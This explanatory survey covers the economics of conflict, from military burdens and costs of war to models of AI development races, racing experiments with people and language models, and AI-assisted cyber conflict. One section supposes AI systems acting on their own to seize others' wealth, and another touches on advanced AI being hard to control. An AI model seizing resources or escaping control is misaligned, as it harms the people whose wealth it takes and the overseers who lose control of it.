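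Ukraine, which is fighting for its survival, is the only country in SIPRI's list whose military spending as a share of GDP falls within the model's range. Its figure of 40 per cent understates the resources available to its army, because SIPRI counts financial military aid as spending by the donor.

### Why the burden is so low

The experiments make one explanation unlikely. If people generally spent much less on conflict than the models predict, this should also have appeared in the laboratory, where subjects instead spend about as much as predicted or considerably more. The gap between the models and the budgets therefore probably comes from differences between the simple model's assumptions and the world. To see how much each difference could explain, we can change one assumption at a time, keep everything else as in the model with two equal rivals and m = 1, and ask what it would take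 to bring the burden down to 2.5 per cent:

| Changed assumption | Value needed |
|---|---|
| Rivals can seize only part of what the other produces | Contested share κ of 5 per cent |
| Arms have less effect on the odds | Decisiveness m of 0.026 |
| One side is weaker | Weaker side has 1/1,600 of all resources |
| Rivals settle and split what they save by not fighting | War would destroy 97 per cent of output |

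Low decisiveness cannot be the main reason military spending is low. If m, the measure of decisiveness, were 0.026, an army twice the size of its enemy would win only 50.4 per cent of the time. Hwang's lower estimate from real battles is 0.7, which is 27 times as high. Inequality between rivals does reduce spending, but the United States spends only 2.8 times as much on its forces as China does. Fear of destruction could be enough to keep spending low between nuclear powers, but most countries have no nuclear weapons.

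The contested share is the only one of the four whose required value looks ordinary. An invader can take an oilfield, but a hospital or a software company is worth little without the cooperation of the people who work there. Evidence on oil supports this explanation. Skaperdas and Vaidya cite a study by Francesco Caselli and colleagues, which found that conflict between two countries was three times as likely when only one had oil, located very near the border, as when neither had any. Another study they cite, of 193 countries, found that discovering a giant oilfield raised the probability of internal armed conflict by 5 to 8 percentage points within four to eight years, from a baseline of 10 percent.

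Still, the 5 per cent comes from assuming two equal rivals and an m of 1, which makes the burden κ/2, so it is not an estimate of κ. On the same assumptions, the world burden of 2.3 per cent that Skaperdas and Vaidya report for 2023 gives a κ of 4.6 per cent. But the result depends as much on the assumptions as on the data. At a burden of 2.5 per cent, κ is about 10 per cent if there are two rivals and m is 0.5, and about 3 per cent if there are ten rivals and m is 1. The burden alone cannot determine κ, m and the number of rivals, and the world does not consist of equal rivals who all face the same odds.

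The formula also takes κ as given, whereas armies help to determine it. A country's output may be safe from its neighbours because it has an army. In the example based on Fearon's model, burdens of 2 to 5 per cent were enough to deter attack where conquest brought little and attack was difficult. These burdens match the observed ones, although each state would lose much more than 5 per cent of its output if it disarmed alone. A low burden can therefore mean that there is little to seize or that deterrence requires little spending, and the budget alone does not show which.

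The damage that arms can do may also reduce military spending. *The Costs of Conflict* notes that nearly all models assume that a war's destructiveness does not depend on how heavily the two sides have armed. If more arms make war more destructive, rivals have a stronger reason to cooperate. Norms against conquest probably reduce spending too, but their effect is hard to isolate. Skaperdas and Vaidya think that these norms are weakening and that wars between states have become more frequent. The world's military burden has risen since 2016, but only from 2.2 to 2.5 per cent.

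Ukraine shows how quickly the military burden can change when deterrence fails. Its economy is about a twelfth the size of Russia's, judging by the two countries' spending and burdens. If both countries' entire output were at stake and m were 1, the model predicts that Ukraine would spend all its output on arms and Russia about 22 per cent. The actual figures, 40 and 7.5 per cent, are much lower, but the weaker side's burden is about five times the stronger side's in both the model and the data. This is a single case, and it differs from the model in an important way, because the war threatens far more of Ukraine's output than of Russia's.

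Finally, the official figures may be too low. Skaperdas and Vaidya point out that the figures omit some spending on intelligence, the long-term care of veterans and research that is civilian in name only. Governments also hide some of their spending. Russia keeps about 79 per cent of its national defence budget secret, and Venezuela has not published figures for several years. But even if the true total were three times SIPRI's, the burden would be 7.5 per cent, still less than a quarter of the lower prediction.

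A larger omission is spending on conflict within countries, such as on police, prisons, private guards and many lawyers. California alone budgeted $14.75 billion for prisons and rehabilitation in 2023–24, about 65 per cent of what it spent on higher education.

### The wider costs of conflict

Arms are only one of the costs of insecurity. Skaperdas and Vaidya have collected estimates of the others, including these:

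| Case | Estimated loss | Main kind of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, cost to the United States only | $4–6 trillion, or 25–40% of one year's GDP | Resources spent on the contest |
| Civil wars, average | 17.5% of output per person each year | Destruction and forgone production |
| Burundi's civil war, 1993–2003 | 34% of output per person each year | Destruction and forgone production |
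| Terrorism in the Basque Country, 1980s and 1990s | About 10% of output per person | Forgone production |
| Insurgency in Andhra Pradesh, India, 1988–2000 | About 16% of output per person | Forgone production |

The estimates are uncertain. The average for civil wars comes from Stefano Costalli and colleagues, but Vincenzo Bove and colleagues estimate an average reduction in GDP of 9.1 per cent, about half as much.

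Skaperdas and Vaidya compare these losses with the output a country loses when taxes and trade barriers discourage useful work and exchange. They report estimates of 0.5 to 2.5 per cent of GDP for taxes and 0.01 to 0.2 per cent for trade barriers, and conclude that conflict costs far more. It clearly costs far more than trade barriers, and for countries at war it clearly costs far more than taxes too. For a country at peace, the difference between conflict and taxes is less striking, because the world's average military burden is about the same as the highest estimate for taxes.

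All the losses in the table are waste in a broad sense, but only the first is mainly the kind that the dissipation ratio measures. Adding the others to military spending would count some losses twice, because a fall in GDP already includes the civilian goods that soldiers would otherwise have made. The American figure also overlaps with military budgets during the wars.

Regional figures can overstate the loss to the world. If terrorism drives a factory from Bilbao to Madrid, the Basque Country loses the factory's output but Spain does not. The move also makes Madrid richer, so a comparison between the two regions exaggerates the damage even to the Basque Country.

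The economic damage from war need not be permanent. Edward Miguel and Gérard Roland found that 25 years after the American bombing of Vietnam, the most heavily bombed regions were no poorer than the rest of the country and had no worse infrastructure. Skaperdas and Vaidya cite this as a sign that good institutions help a country recover. Such comparisons leave out the people who died. They also leave out the risk of disasters that could have happened but did not, because budgets and output statistics record only what took place.

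## AI development races that put the prize itself at risk

A developer of advanced AI that hurries may be like the salvage crew that skips bracing the hull. Economists have recently modeled AI races in which speed improves a developer's chance of winning but also raises the hazard, the probability per unit of time of a disaster, given that none has happened yet. In several of these models development is free, so the dissipation ratio stays at zero even though competition can destroy most of the prize's expected value.

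Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of this kind, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. Each team chooses once how much safety to give up for speed, and the winning team's precautions determine the risk of disaster. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) recall one surprising result in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*: disaster can become more likely when teams know more about each other's progress. But because teams choose only once, they can't respond when a rival slows down.

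### When racing firms stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can respond. Each advances its technology at a steady pace until it decides to stop, after which it cannot start again. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The hazard depends on how advanced the leading firm's technology is, and lasts only while that technology is still advancing. Once both firms have stopped, they keep earning from what they have built.

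Suppose advancing a little further would raise a firm's profits permanently by 3 per cent, but with a 2 per cent chance of losing everything. The firm gains on average, so it continues. It stops when the percentage gain from advancing further equals the chance of losing everything. The discount rate doesn't affect this rule, because both the gain and the possible loss are proportional to the value of all future profits.

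The proportional gain also depends on the rival. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm sees at once when the other stops, the more advanced firm's final technology lies between two levels:

- **The floor** is where a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced at all.
- **The ceiling** is where a firm would stop if its rival were exactly level with it and stayed there.

The race cannot pass the ceiling because, from that point on, each firm prefers to stop if the other does. Either firm can then end the race by stopping, since the other will see it and stop too.

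In one of their examples, firms compete for market share, which follows the difference form of the contest success function, with technology in place of arms. When two firms are level, the proportional gain from advancing is 0.3 + k/2, where 0.3 comes from having a better product and k/2 from taking customers from the rival. The hazard at technology level x is 0.2 × e^(0.4x). If k is 1, the gain is 0.8, and the hazard reaches 0.8 at x = 3.5, which is the ceiling.

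Taking customers from the rival is only a transfer, so firms that could sign a binding agreement to stop at the same level would ignore this part of the gain and stop when the hazard reaches 0.3. The table shows how far the technology advances in each case, with the probability of disaster along the way in brackets.

| Effect of a lead on market share (k) | Binding agreement | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
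| 0 | 1.0 (22%) | 1.0 (22%) | 1.0 (22%) |
| 1 | 1.0 (22%) | 1.9 (44%) | 3.5 (78%) |
| 2 | 1.0 (22%) | 1.6 (36%) | 4.7 (94%) |

When k is 1, both firms advance to the ceiling in one equilibrium. Competition for customers then raises the probability of disaster from 22 to 78 per cent, although neither firm spends anything on the contest. When k is above about 1.8, one firm may stop early, below the ceiling. The other firm soon has most of the market, which leaves it less to gain from advancing, so it stops earlier too.

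A higher hazard makes the firms stop sooner, but only because stopping ends the danger. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a technology that stays dangerous after development stops. A firm then faces the existing hazard whether or not it stops, so only the increase in hazard from further progress gives it a reason to stop. In the example with k = 1, the ceiling disappears. Raising the hazard by the same amount at every level now prolongs the race, because firms that already face a high risk have less future profit to protect.

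### Monitoring and trust

Real developers may not know for months whether a rival has stopped. In the next version of the model, each firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. If the average delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, because a firm that stops loses ground while the danger continues. If the delay is short, every equilibrium ends in a stop, but each firm would like the other to stop first. The advantage of stopping second lasts only until the second firm learns that the first has stopped, so the race goes only slightly beyond the ceiling.

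In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 50 per cent a year, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 25 per cent a year. The discount rate is 10 per cent a year and the hazard rate is 1 a year, which means a 63 per cent chance of disaster in the first year. Racing forever is an equilibrium only if news takes more than 15 years to arrive on average. When the danger is this great and both firms are known to be rational, even poor monitoring is therefore enough to rule out racing forever.

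Trust matters more. Suppose each firm suspects that its rival may be of a type that never stops, whatever it sees. If news takes two years on average in the same example, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational:

- Below 9 per cent, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium.
- Between 9 and 17 per cent, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria.
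- Above 17 per cent, stopping at once is still an equilibrium, and two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. At 50 per cent, the probability that they do is at most 4 per cent.

These thresholds are low because the hazard is so high that stopping is worthwhile even though the rival may not be rational. If the hazard were 0.6 a year, the firms would be certain to race to ruin unless they put the chance of a rational rival at 38 per cent or more.

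Better monitoring can also make things worse. When firms plan to stop at the same time and news travels fast, each is tempted to keep going until it confirms that the other has stopped. In the example with a hazard of 1, suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational. If news of a stop takes longer than about 28 months to arrive, they can still agree to stop together. If it takes between 7 and 28 months, they race to ruin in every equilibrium. If it takes less than 7 months, a firm can stop first and expect a rational rival to follow.

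### Pausing until safety catches up

A real developer that stops can start again. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", meaning slowing development so that safety research can catch up. The heads of several other American AI companies soon supported the idea. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when firms that care only about profits would slow down without a government forcing them to.

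In this case, two firms can change their speed at any time. Safety research advances at a constant rate, slower than the firms' top speed, and the hazard is zero unless the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research. Suppose safety research advances at half the firms' top speed and profits respond to progress as in the previous example. If both firms race, their profits grow by 25 per cent a year. If both keep pace with safety research, their profits grow by 12.5 per cent a year and there is no danger.

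If the hazard of racing is below 12.5 per cent a year, the firms lose less from it than they would lose in growth by slowing down, so racing is an equilibrium and permanent joint pacing is not. If the hazard is above 25 per cent, racing all the time is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm does better by slowing to the pace of safety even while its rival races, although it gives up half of its own 50 per cent growth. Between the two values, both pacing and racing are equilibria, and a firm wants to slow down only if its rival will too.

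Faster safety research lowers both limits because firms lose less by waiting for it. If safety research advances at 80 per cent of the firms' top speed, the limits fall to 5 and 10 per cent. The model takes the speed of safety research as given, although in reality it depends partly on the firms themselves.

Secret progress makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a fixed delay between a firm building a new model and deploying it, which is when its rival finds out. With a discount rate of 30 per cent and a hazard of 20 per cent, their formula implies that pacing can survive a delay of up to about four and a half years. With a hazard of 13 per cent and the same discount rate, pacing fails once the delay exceeds three months. This version assumes that a model is harmless until the firm deploys it, so it leaves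 out accidents during development.

### Three labs and a shared catastrophe

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) attempts a rough calculation of how much faster real companies are going than they would if they coordinated, which none of the examples above estimates. In its model, three labs are in a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to put into making its AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three stand to gain. If they survive, one lab wins a prize worth half the industry's final value. A lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win, and a one-year lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

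In the baseline, the three labs put half their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. If a common rule required all three to devote the same share to research, chosen to maximise their joint gains, they would take 69 months and the probability of catastrophe would be 5.8 per cent.

The labs race so fast because none of them gains by slowing down alone. A lab that arrived a month later would lose 0.25 per cent of the value of its stake through discounting and another 2.5 per cent through worse odds of winning, or 2.75 per cent in total. Every lab's chance of survival would rise by about 2.75 per cent, but the delaying lab counts only its own gain, which roughly equals its loss, and ignores the equal gains of the other two. If all three delayed together, survival would rise by three times as much, and each lab would lose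 only the 0.25 per cent because its odds of winning would not change.

Two forces are therefore at work: the contest for the prize, and each lab's disregard for the danger it creates for the others. Gan removes them one at a time:

| | Computing power used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs race, but each counts the danger to all | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
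| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The share of the risk attributed to the contest depends on whether the contest is removed before or after the labs start counting the danger to everyone. Removing it first lowers the probability of catastrophe by 63 percentage points out of a possible 69, or 91 per cent. Removing it second lowers the probability by 27 points, or 39 per cent. The average of the two shares is 65 per cent. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other's effects. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the harm it causes acts as if every private benefit of speed, including better odds of winning, were three times as large.

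The 18 months and the 75 per cent are inputs taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and reflect its judgment. Gan also assumed that racing labs use half their computing power for capability research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The contest therefore accounts for whatever discounting and the shared danger cannot explain, which is partly why its share of the blame is so large. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent, and the contest's average share falls to 44 per cent.

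Below about 12 per cent, labs would not race at the assumed speed, however strong the contest. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, though not for a takeoff at full speed.

The benefit of delay also depends on the assumption that safety knowledge builds up over time. Without that assumption, a longer takeoff would only expose the labs to danger for longer, and even a common rule would not slow them down. The common rule is not the best policy for society either, because it maximises only the labs' joint gains. It leaves out other victims of a catastrophe, who would favour more caution, and people who would benefit from having advanced AI sooner.

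### Slowing down alone, audits and open research

If one of Gan's three labs alone adopts the research share set by the common rule, the other two cut their own research shares only from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Adding labs shortens the race and makes catastrophe more likely. Two racing labs would take 28 months, with a 53 per cent probability of catastrophe, while four would take 15 months, with an 81 per cent probability.

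Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. By his account, it commits each company to internal safety controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so in the model it leaves the incentive to race unchanged.

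Audits could still reduce the danger if they led labs to do more safety work. If every lab raised its safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. The labs would offset part of the benefit by putting all their remaining computing power into capability research. If they did the same amount of safety research but also followed a common rule on speed, the probability would be 4.1 per cent. The model cannot be used to estimate how much safety work audits would add.

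In theory, publishing every capability finding immediately would slow the labs as much as a common rule would. No lab could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of advancing the technology that all of them use. In practice, as Gan acknowledges, labs would publish late or keep some work private, and rivals abroad would also learn from what the labs published.

### Whether a greater danger deters anyone

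Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (first released in December 2025), argues that the size of a shared disaster has no effect on a race already under way, so the threat of a worse disaster would not make rivals hold back.

Suppose two states are each able to deploy an AI worth 100 to whoever deploys it first. Deployment costs 10, and the AI has a 60 per cent chance of being safe. Otherwise it causes a disaster that harms both states equally. Their expected payoffs are:

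| Cost of the disaster to each state | Deploy first | Let the rival deploy first | Advantage of going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | −20 | 50 |
| 200 | −30 | −80 | 50 |
| 1,000 | −350 | −400 | 50 |

The advantage of going first is always 50, because the expected loss from the disaster is the same in both columns. In the last two rows, a state deploys an AI that it expects will leave it worse off. Tan calls this the "suicide region", and it grows as the disaster becomes more harmful.

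The danger can even speed up the race if each state thinks it is more careful than its rival. If a state believes its own AI has a 60 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 50 per cent chance, the advantage of going first rises to 70 when the loss from a disaster is 200, and to 150 when the loss is 1,000.

Tan proposes two remedies. The first is to make the state or company that deploys first liable for the damage, which breaks the symmetry between the two columns. The money would be hard to collect after a catastrophe, so Tan relies on the threat of liability to deter unsafe deployment beforehand. The second is to share the prize. In the example, neither side would hurry to be first if the side that came second received at least 42 per cent of it.

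The table leaves out a third possibility, that neither state deploys. Both would then get zero, which is better than −30. With a loss of 200 from the disaster, neither state would deploy if each expected the other to hold back. Tan excludes this outcome by assuming that the rival will deploy if given the chance.

Roussel and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion. In their model, two states choose whether to race or pause, and the safety of superintelligence depends on the choice made by the state that develops it first. The chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent if that state raced and zero if it paused. Pausing makes a state less likely to win, but in one scenario with equally capable states, one that pauses while the other races still wins 18 per cent of the time.

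If both states race in that scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 15 per cent. If one pauses, it falls to 12.3 per cent, because the pausing state may win. This reduction of 2.7 percentage points outweighs the pausing state's lower chance of winning if the catastrophe would be bad enough. The table shows when this happens for equal states, with the harm from a catastrophe measured relative to a safe victory, which is worth 1.

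| | Both pausing is an equilibrium if a catastrophe costs at least | Both racing is no longer an equilibrium if it costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the benefit | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes everything, outcome more uncertain | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Between the two values in each row, a state wants to pause only if it trusts the other to pause as well. Inequality between the states can prevent a joint pause. If one state would win an even race 88 per cent of the time and the loss from a catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses while the weaker state races to catch up.

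Tan disagrees with Roussel and colleagues because they make different assumptions about whether one side's restraint lowers the shared danger. In Tan's model, waiting changes who deploys the AI but not how likely it is to cause a disaster, so the reduction of 2.7 percentage points would be zero. Fudenberg and Koh's first model falls between the two, because restraint lowers the danger if the rival sees it and responds. In Gan's calculation, restraint lowers the danger only partly.

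Tan's assumption fits two developers that are about to deploy similar systems and cannot influence each other, while that of Roussel and colleagues fits an earlier stage, when a more careful developer could still win. But their "pause" is really slow, perfectly safe development, since a state that halted all work could not win. If pausing meant giving up any chance of victory, or still carried some risk, it would be less attractive. Their figure of 15 per cent is a judgment based on widely differing surveys of researchers.

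### Experiments with people and language models

In Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 340 people completed an online game in pairs, each playing a company. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate reward. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

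A player who won the race after always choosing unsafe development lost all their points with a probability of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. A winner who had chosen it in half the rounds faced half that risk. In a race of nine rounds, two players who always chose safe development would earn 59 points each. If both always chose unsafe development, they would expect 61 points each in the 10 per cent group, 27 in the 60 per cent group and 7 in the 90 per cent group.

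Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but they found no difference. People's general attitude to risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices either. The 10 per cent group, which they added later, did differ from the other two. It seems to have played less safely, though the paper is inconsistent about the direction.

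The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the opponent's previous move. If the opponent had just chosen unsafe development, the odds that a player would do the same more than doubled. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both had played safe, players who were further behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two full analyses, and only narrowly. A simpler analysis found a slight tendency in the opposite direction. The researchers found all these patterns by exploring the data after their predictions had failed, so a new experiment is needed to confirm them.

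In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game against copies of themselves. They compared 60 records of play from each of seven models with those of the human players. The table shows how often each chose unsafe development in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
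| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

GPT-5.4-nano chose unsafe development about as often as people did, but people responded mainly to the opponent's last move, while no single factor predicted the model's choices well. People also differed from one another much more than copies of the same model did, for most models.

Adding competitors had no consistent effect. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 20 per cent of the time when it was leading and 33 per cent when it was last. When it was instructed to play an executive at the top of a risk-taking scale, the pattern reversed, and it chose unsafe development 63 per cent of the time when leading and 50 per cent when last.

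It is also unclear how well language models understand the game. When Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time. But it correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time, and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent of the time. In a separate test, telling a different story about the same game changed the share of unsafe choices by up to 34 percentage points. The seven models in the main comparison did not take the full test of understanding, so their choices may reflect the wording of the instructions as much as any strategy.

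In both experiments, unsafe choices endanger only the player who makes them. To test a shared hazard, experimenters could run a game in which one player's accident wipes out both players' earnings. They could then increase the loss from an accident and see whether people slow down, as Roussel and colleagues would predict, or race just as fast, as Tan would predict.

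## Would rivals with advanced AI waste most of what they compete for?

The guns-versus-butter model is not limited to human armies. It applies to any actors that can seize what others produce, whether they are states, companies or AI systems acting on their own. The argument that such actors would waste most of their wealth in a world with advanced AI rests on six premises:

- No agreement binds the rivals.
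- They can seize much of each other's wealth, so the contested share, κ, is high.
- A lead in spending or capability usually decides who wins, so decisiveness, m, is high.
- Several rivals stay evenly matched, so n is high.
- What they spend on the contest has no other use.
- Growing richer does not lower the share they waste.

For equal rivals without a binding agreement, the model gives this share of resources spent on arms:

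arms share = ms / (1 − s + ms), where s = κ(n − 1)/n

The table shows the share in per cent for low, middle and high values.

| Contested share κ | Rivals n | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| 5% | 3 | 1.7 | 3.3 | up to 5 |
| 5% | 10 | 2.3 | 4.5 | up to 5 |
| 50% | 2 | 14 | 25 | 40 |
| 50% | 3 | 20 | 33 | 50 |
| 50% | 10 | 29 | 45 | up to 50 |
| 100% | 2 | 33 | 50 | 67 |
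| 100% | 3 | 50 | 67 | 80 |
| 100% | 10 | 82 | 90 | 95 |

Where the table has "up to", the formula gives a figure above κ and no longer holds, because a rival would do better to disarm. Rivals in this model never spend more than κ on average, so they can waste most of their resources only if more than half of their output is open to seizure. When m is 1, even that is not always enough. Two rivals waste at most half of their resources, three waste most of theirs only if κ is above 75 per cent, and ten only if κ is above 56 per cent.

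### Agreements without an enforcer

The formula applies only if no agreement binds the rivals, because rivals with a binding agreement would keep no arms. Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that without a higher authority, a contract matters only if the parties can enforce it themselves, which requires a credible threat of force. An agreement to disarm therefore weakens the parties' only means of enforcing it.

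AI could make agreements easier or harder to check. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) discusses a race between states to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. It argues that a state's superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and stand apart from the rest of the economy, and that inspections have worked in the past under these conditions. That separation is doubtful if the companies with the most advanced AI also sell it to the public, because the same chips and engineers then serve both purposes. Software is also much easier to copy and hide than a missile.

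Katzke and Futerman have a more basic objection to the premise. They believe informed states would prefer mutual restraint to a race and would race only if they expected others to. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. In the oilfield example at the start, each state gained by arming against an unarmed neighbour, so only an enforcer could keep the peace. States in a trust dilemma can keep the peace without one if each can see that the other is holding back.

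Critics of a moratorium reply that rivals are plainly not holding back. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive has announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with investments of more than $53 billion. But this does not settle which dilemma the rivals face, because a company that expects others to race will race in either one.

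Rivals who do not yet know which of them will come out ahead have another reason to make a deal. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* compares such deals to mutual insurance, where members pay into a pot that compensates whoever suffers a loss. Suppose two states each have an even chance of ending up with 90 or 10. If both dislike risk, they would rather agree now to take 50 each. But the state that ends up with 90 would then have to hand over 40, and nobody can force it to.

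### How much rivals could seize

Today κ may be low partly because most businesses are worth little to a conqueror unless their staff cooperate. AI could remove this protection. Whoever controls the robots in an automated factory can run it without staff, so an automated economy might be as easy to exploit as an oilfield. Thieves can also copy designs and trained AI models from the other side of the world, although this is not quite seizure, because the owner loses its lead but keeps the original.

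On the other hand, an owner who can destroy its wealth may not need to guard it. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) assumes that advanced civilisations would not try to take each other's territory, because the owner could destroy the resources there and leave the invader with a loss. The owner of an automated factory might also be able to erase its software and wreck its machines. If invaders believed the threat, κ would be low even without police or courts. But the threat fails if an attacker can take over the controls before the owner notices, so the safety of an automated economy depends largely on its software.

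### Attack and defence in software

In October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by about 70 per cent of websites, released fixes for two critical flaws that let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. AI had discovered the flaws, and *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that it found them before attackers did. The defenders were still nearly too late. *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the fixes came out. After the release, website operators spent a day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the new version and how to tell whether they had installed it.

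*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models this kind of conflict as a contest in which an attacker and a defender both invest in AI. One more unit of investment by the attacker raises the chance of a break-in, and one more unit by the defender lowers it. Let c be the ratio of the first effect to the second before either side has invested, in a system with one point of entry. If c is below 1, the defender's investment has the larger effect.

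A large organisation has many points of entry, and its security staff can't watch them all closely. If they divide their attention equally among N points, the ratio becomes:

attacker's advantage = cN / (1 + γ(N − 1))

γ measures how much a warning from one point of entry helps to protect the others. It is 0 if the warning is useless elsewhere and 1 if it is equally useful at every point. The table shows the ratio when c is 0.5, which gives the defender an advantage at the start.

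| Usefulness of warnings elsewhere, γ | 1 point of entry | 10 points | 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

As the number of entry points grows, the ratio approaches c/γ. In this example, a defender of any size keeps its advantage if γ is at least 0.5. Bono does not estimate c or γ from data, so it remains unclear which side has the advantage today. The ratio compares only the next unit of spending on each side and doesn't give the probability of a break-in.

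The defender's advantage can shrink as the defender invests in AI, because attackers use AI to get round defences, and a larger defence gives them more to get round. Suppose c is 0.5, and one unit of AI would roughly double the attacker's strength and halve the effect of the defender's AI. In Bono's formula, the defender then loses its advantage after investing a quarter of a unit. Half of this change comes from attackers adapting, and half from ordinary diminishing returns.

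Defenders can also use AI to attack their own systems and repair the flaws it finds. Bono expects this to reduce the problem but not solve it. An attacker can exploit a flaw at once, while a defender has to repair it without breaking a system that people are using, as the PHP operators found.

A mathematical proof could protect a system better than repairs do. AI can help write proofs that a program is free of certain kinds of flaw, and a computer can check them. Attackers cannot adapt to a correct proof, so those flaws no longer make the program a point of entry. But if γ is 0.1, reducing the points of entry from 100 to 10 lowers the attacker's advantage only from 4.6 to 2.6, and the defender regains the advantage only when two are left. A proof also covers only the properties that someone thought to specify, and does not stop an attacker who steals a password or bribes an employee.

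Better sharing of warnings could lower both κ and the cost of defence. Bono argues that organisations spend too much on their own protection, because a well-protected firm mostly diverts attackers to its neighbours. He also argues that they share too few warnings, because most of the benefit goes to others. Every other operator could have used Amazon's early record of an attack on PHP, for example. This is an economic argument, which Bono has not derived for many defenders. Sharing helps less when attackers corrupt a supplier's software, because the damage spreads automatically to its customers and warnings can help only with what the attackers do next.

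### Whether a lead decides the contest

When two rivals have everything at stake, the share of resources they spend on arms is m/(m + 1). Hwang's two estimates of m from past wars, 0.7 and 3.4, give shares of 41 and 77 per cent. Nobody has a comparable estimate for a conflict fought with advanced AI.

There are two reasons to expect a high value. Identical software behaves more predictably than soldiers, whose skill and morale vary, so luck would matter less. A leader might also use its AI to develop better AI, so that a small lead grows. But an advantage in software may not last if rivals can copy it, and even a large lead in AI may be of little use against an opponent with nuclear weapons.

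Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it brought a sudden leap in military capability and could stop a nuclear power from retaliating. If progress were gradual, they argue, rivals could keep up by developing their own AI.

If both conditions hold, the race itself creates dangers. A state that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack data centres and chip factories before its rival finishes. Katzke and Futerman think it would hold back only if it did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project or believed it could win the race. The rapid progress that would make AI decisive would also make it harder to control. Whoever did control such a system could dominate their own country as well as its enemies, which Katzke and Futerman consider incompatible with liberal democracy.

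These losses come on top of the arms share, and they give both sides a reason for restraint that the formula leaves out. In the formula, greater decisiveness only makes rivals spend more.

### Whether rivals stay evenly matched

AI could increase the number of serious rivals by making it cheaper to compete. Bono notes that free models and rented AI services have given every kind of attacker access to advanced tools for cyberattacks. Katzke and Futerman, by contrast, expect that only rich states with access to data centres and chip factories could build the first superintelligence. AI might therefore lead to thousands of rivals in cybercrime but only two or three in a contest for military supremacy.

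If one of them pulls far ahead, the waste falls. Suppose that A has resources of 198 and B has 2, everything is at stake and m is 1. B puts everything into arms, but A spends only 18, so together they spend 10 per cent of their resources on arms instead of the 50 per cent they would spend as equals. B can still expect 18, a tenth of the output, despite starting with a hundredth of the resources. A small actor with cheap weapons could therefore remain a serious nuisance long after falling behind.

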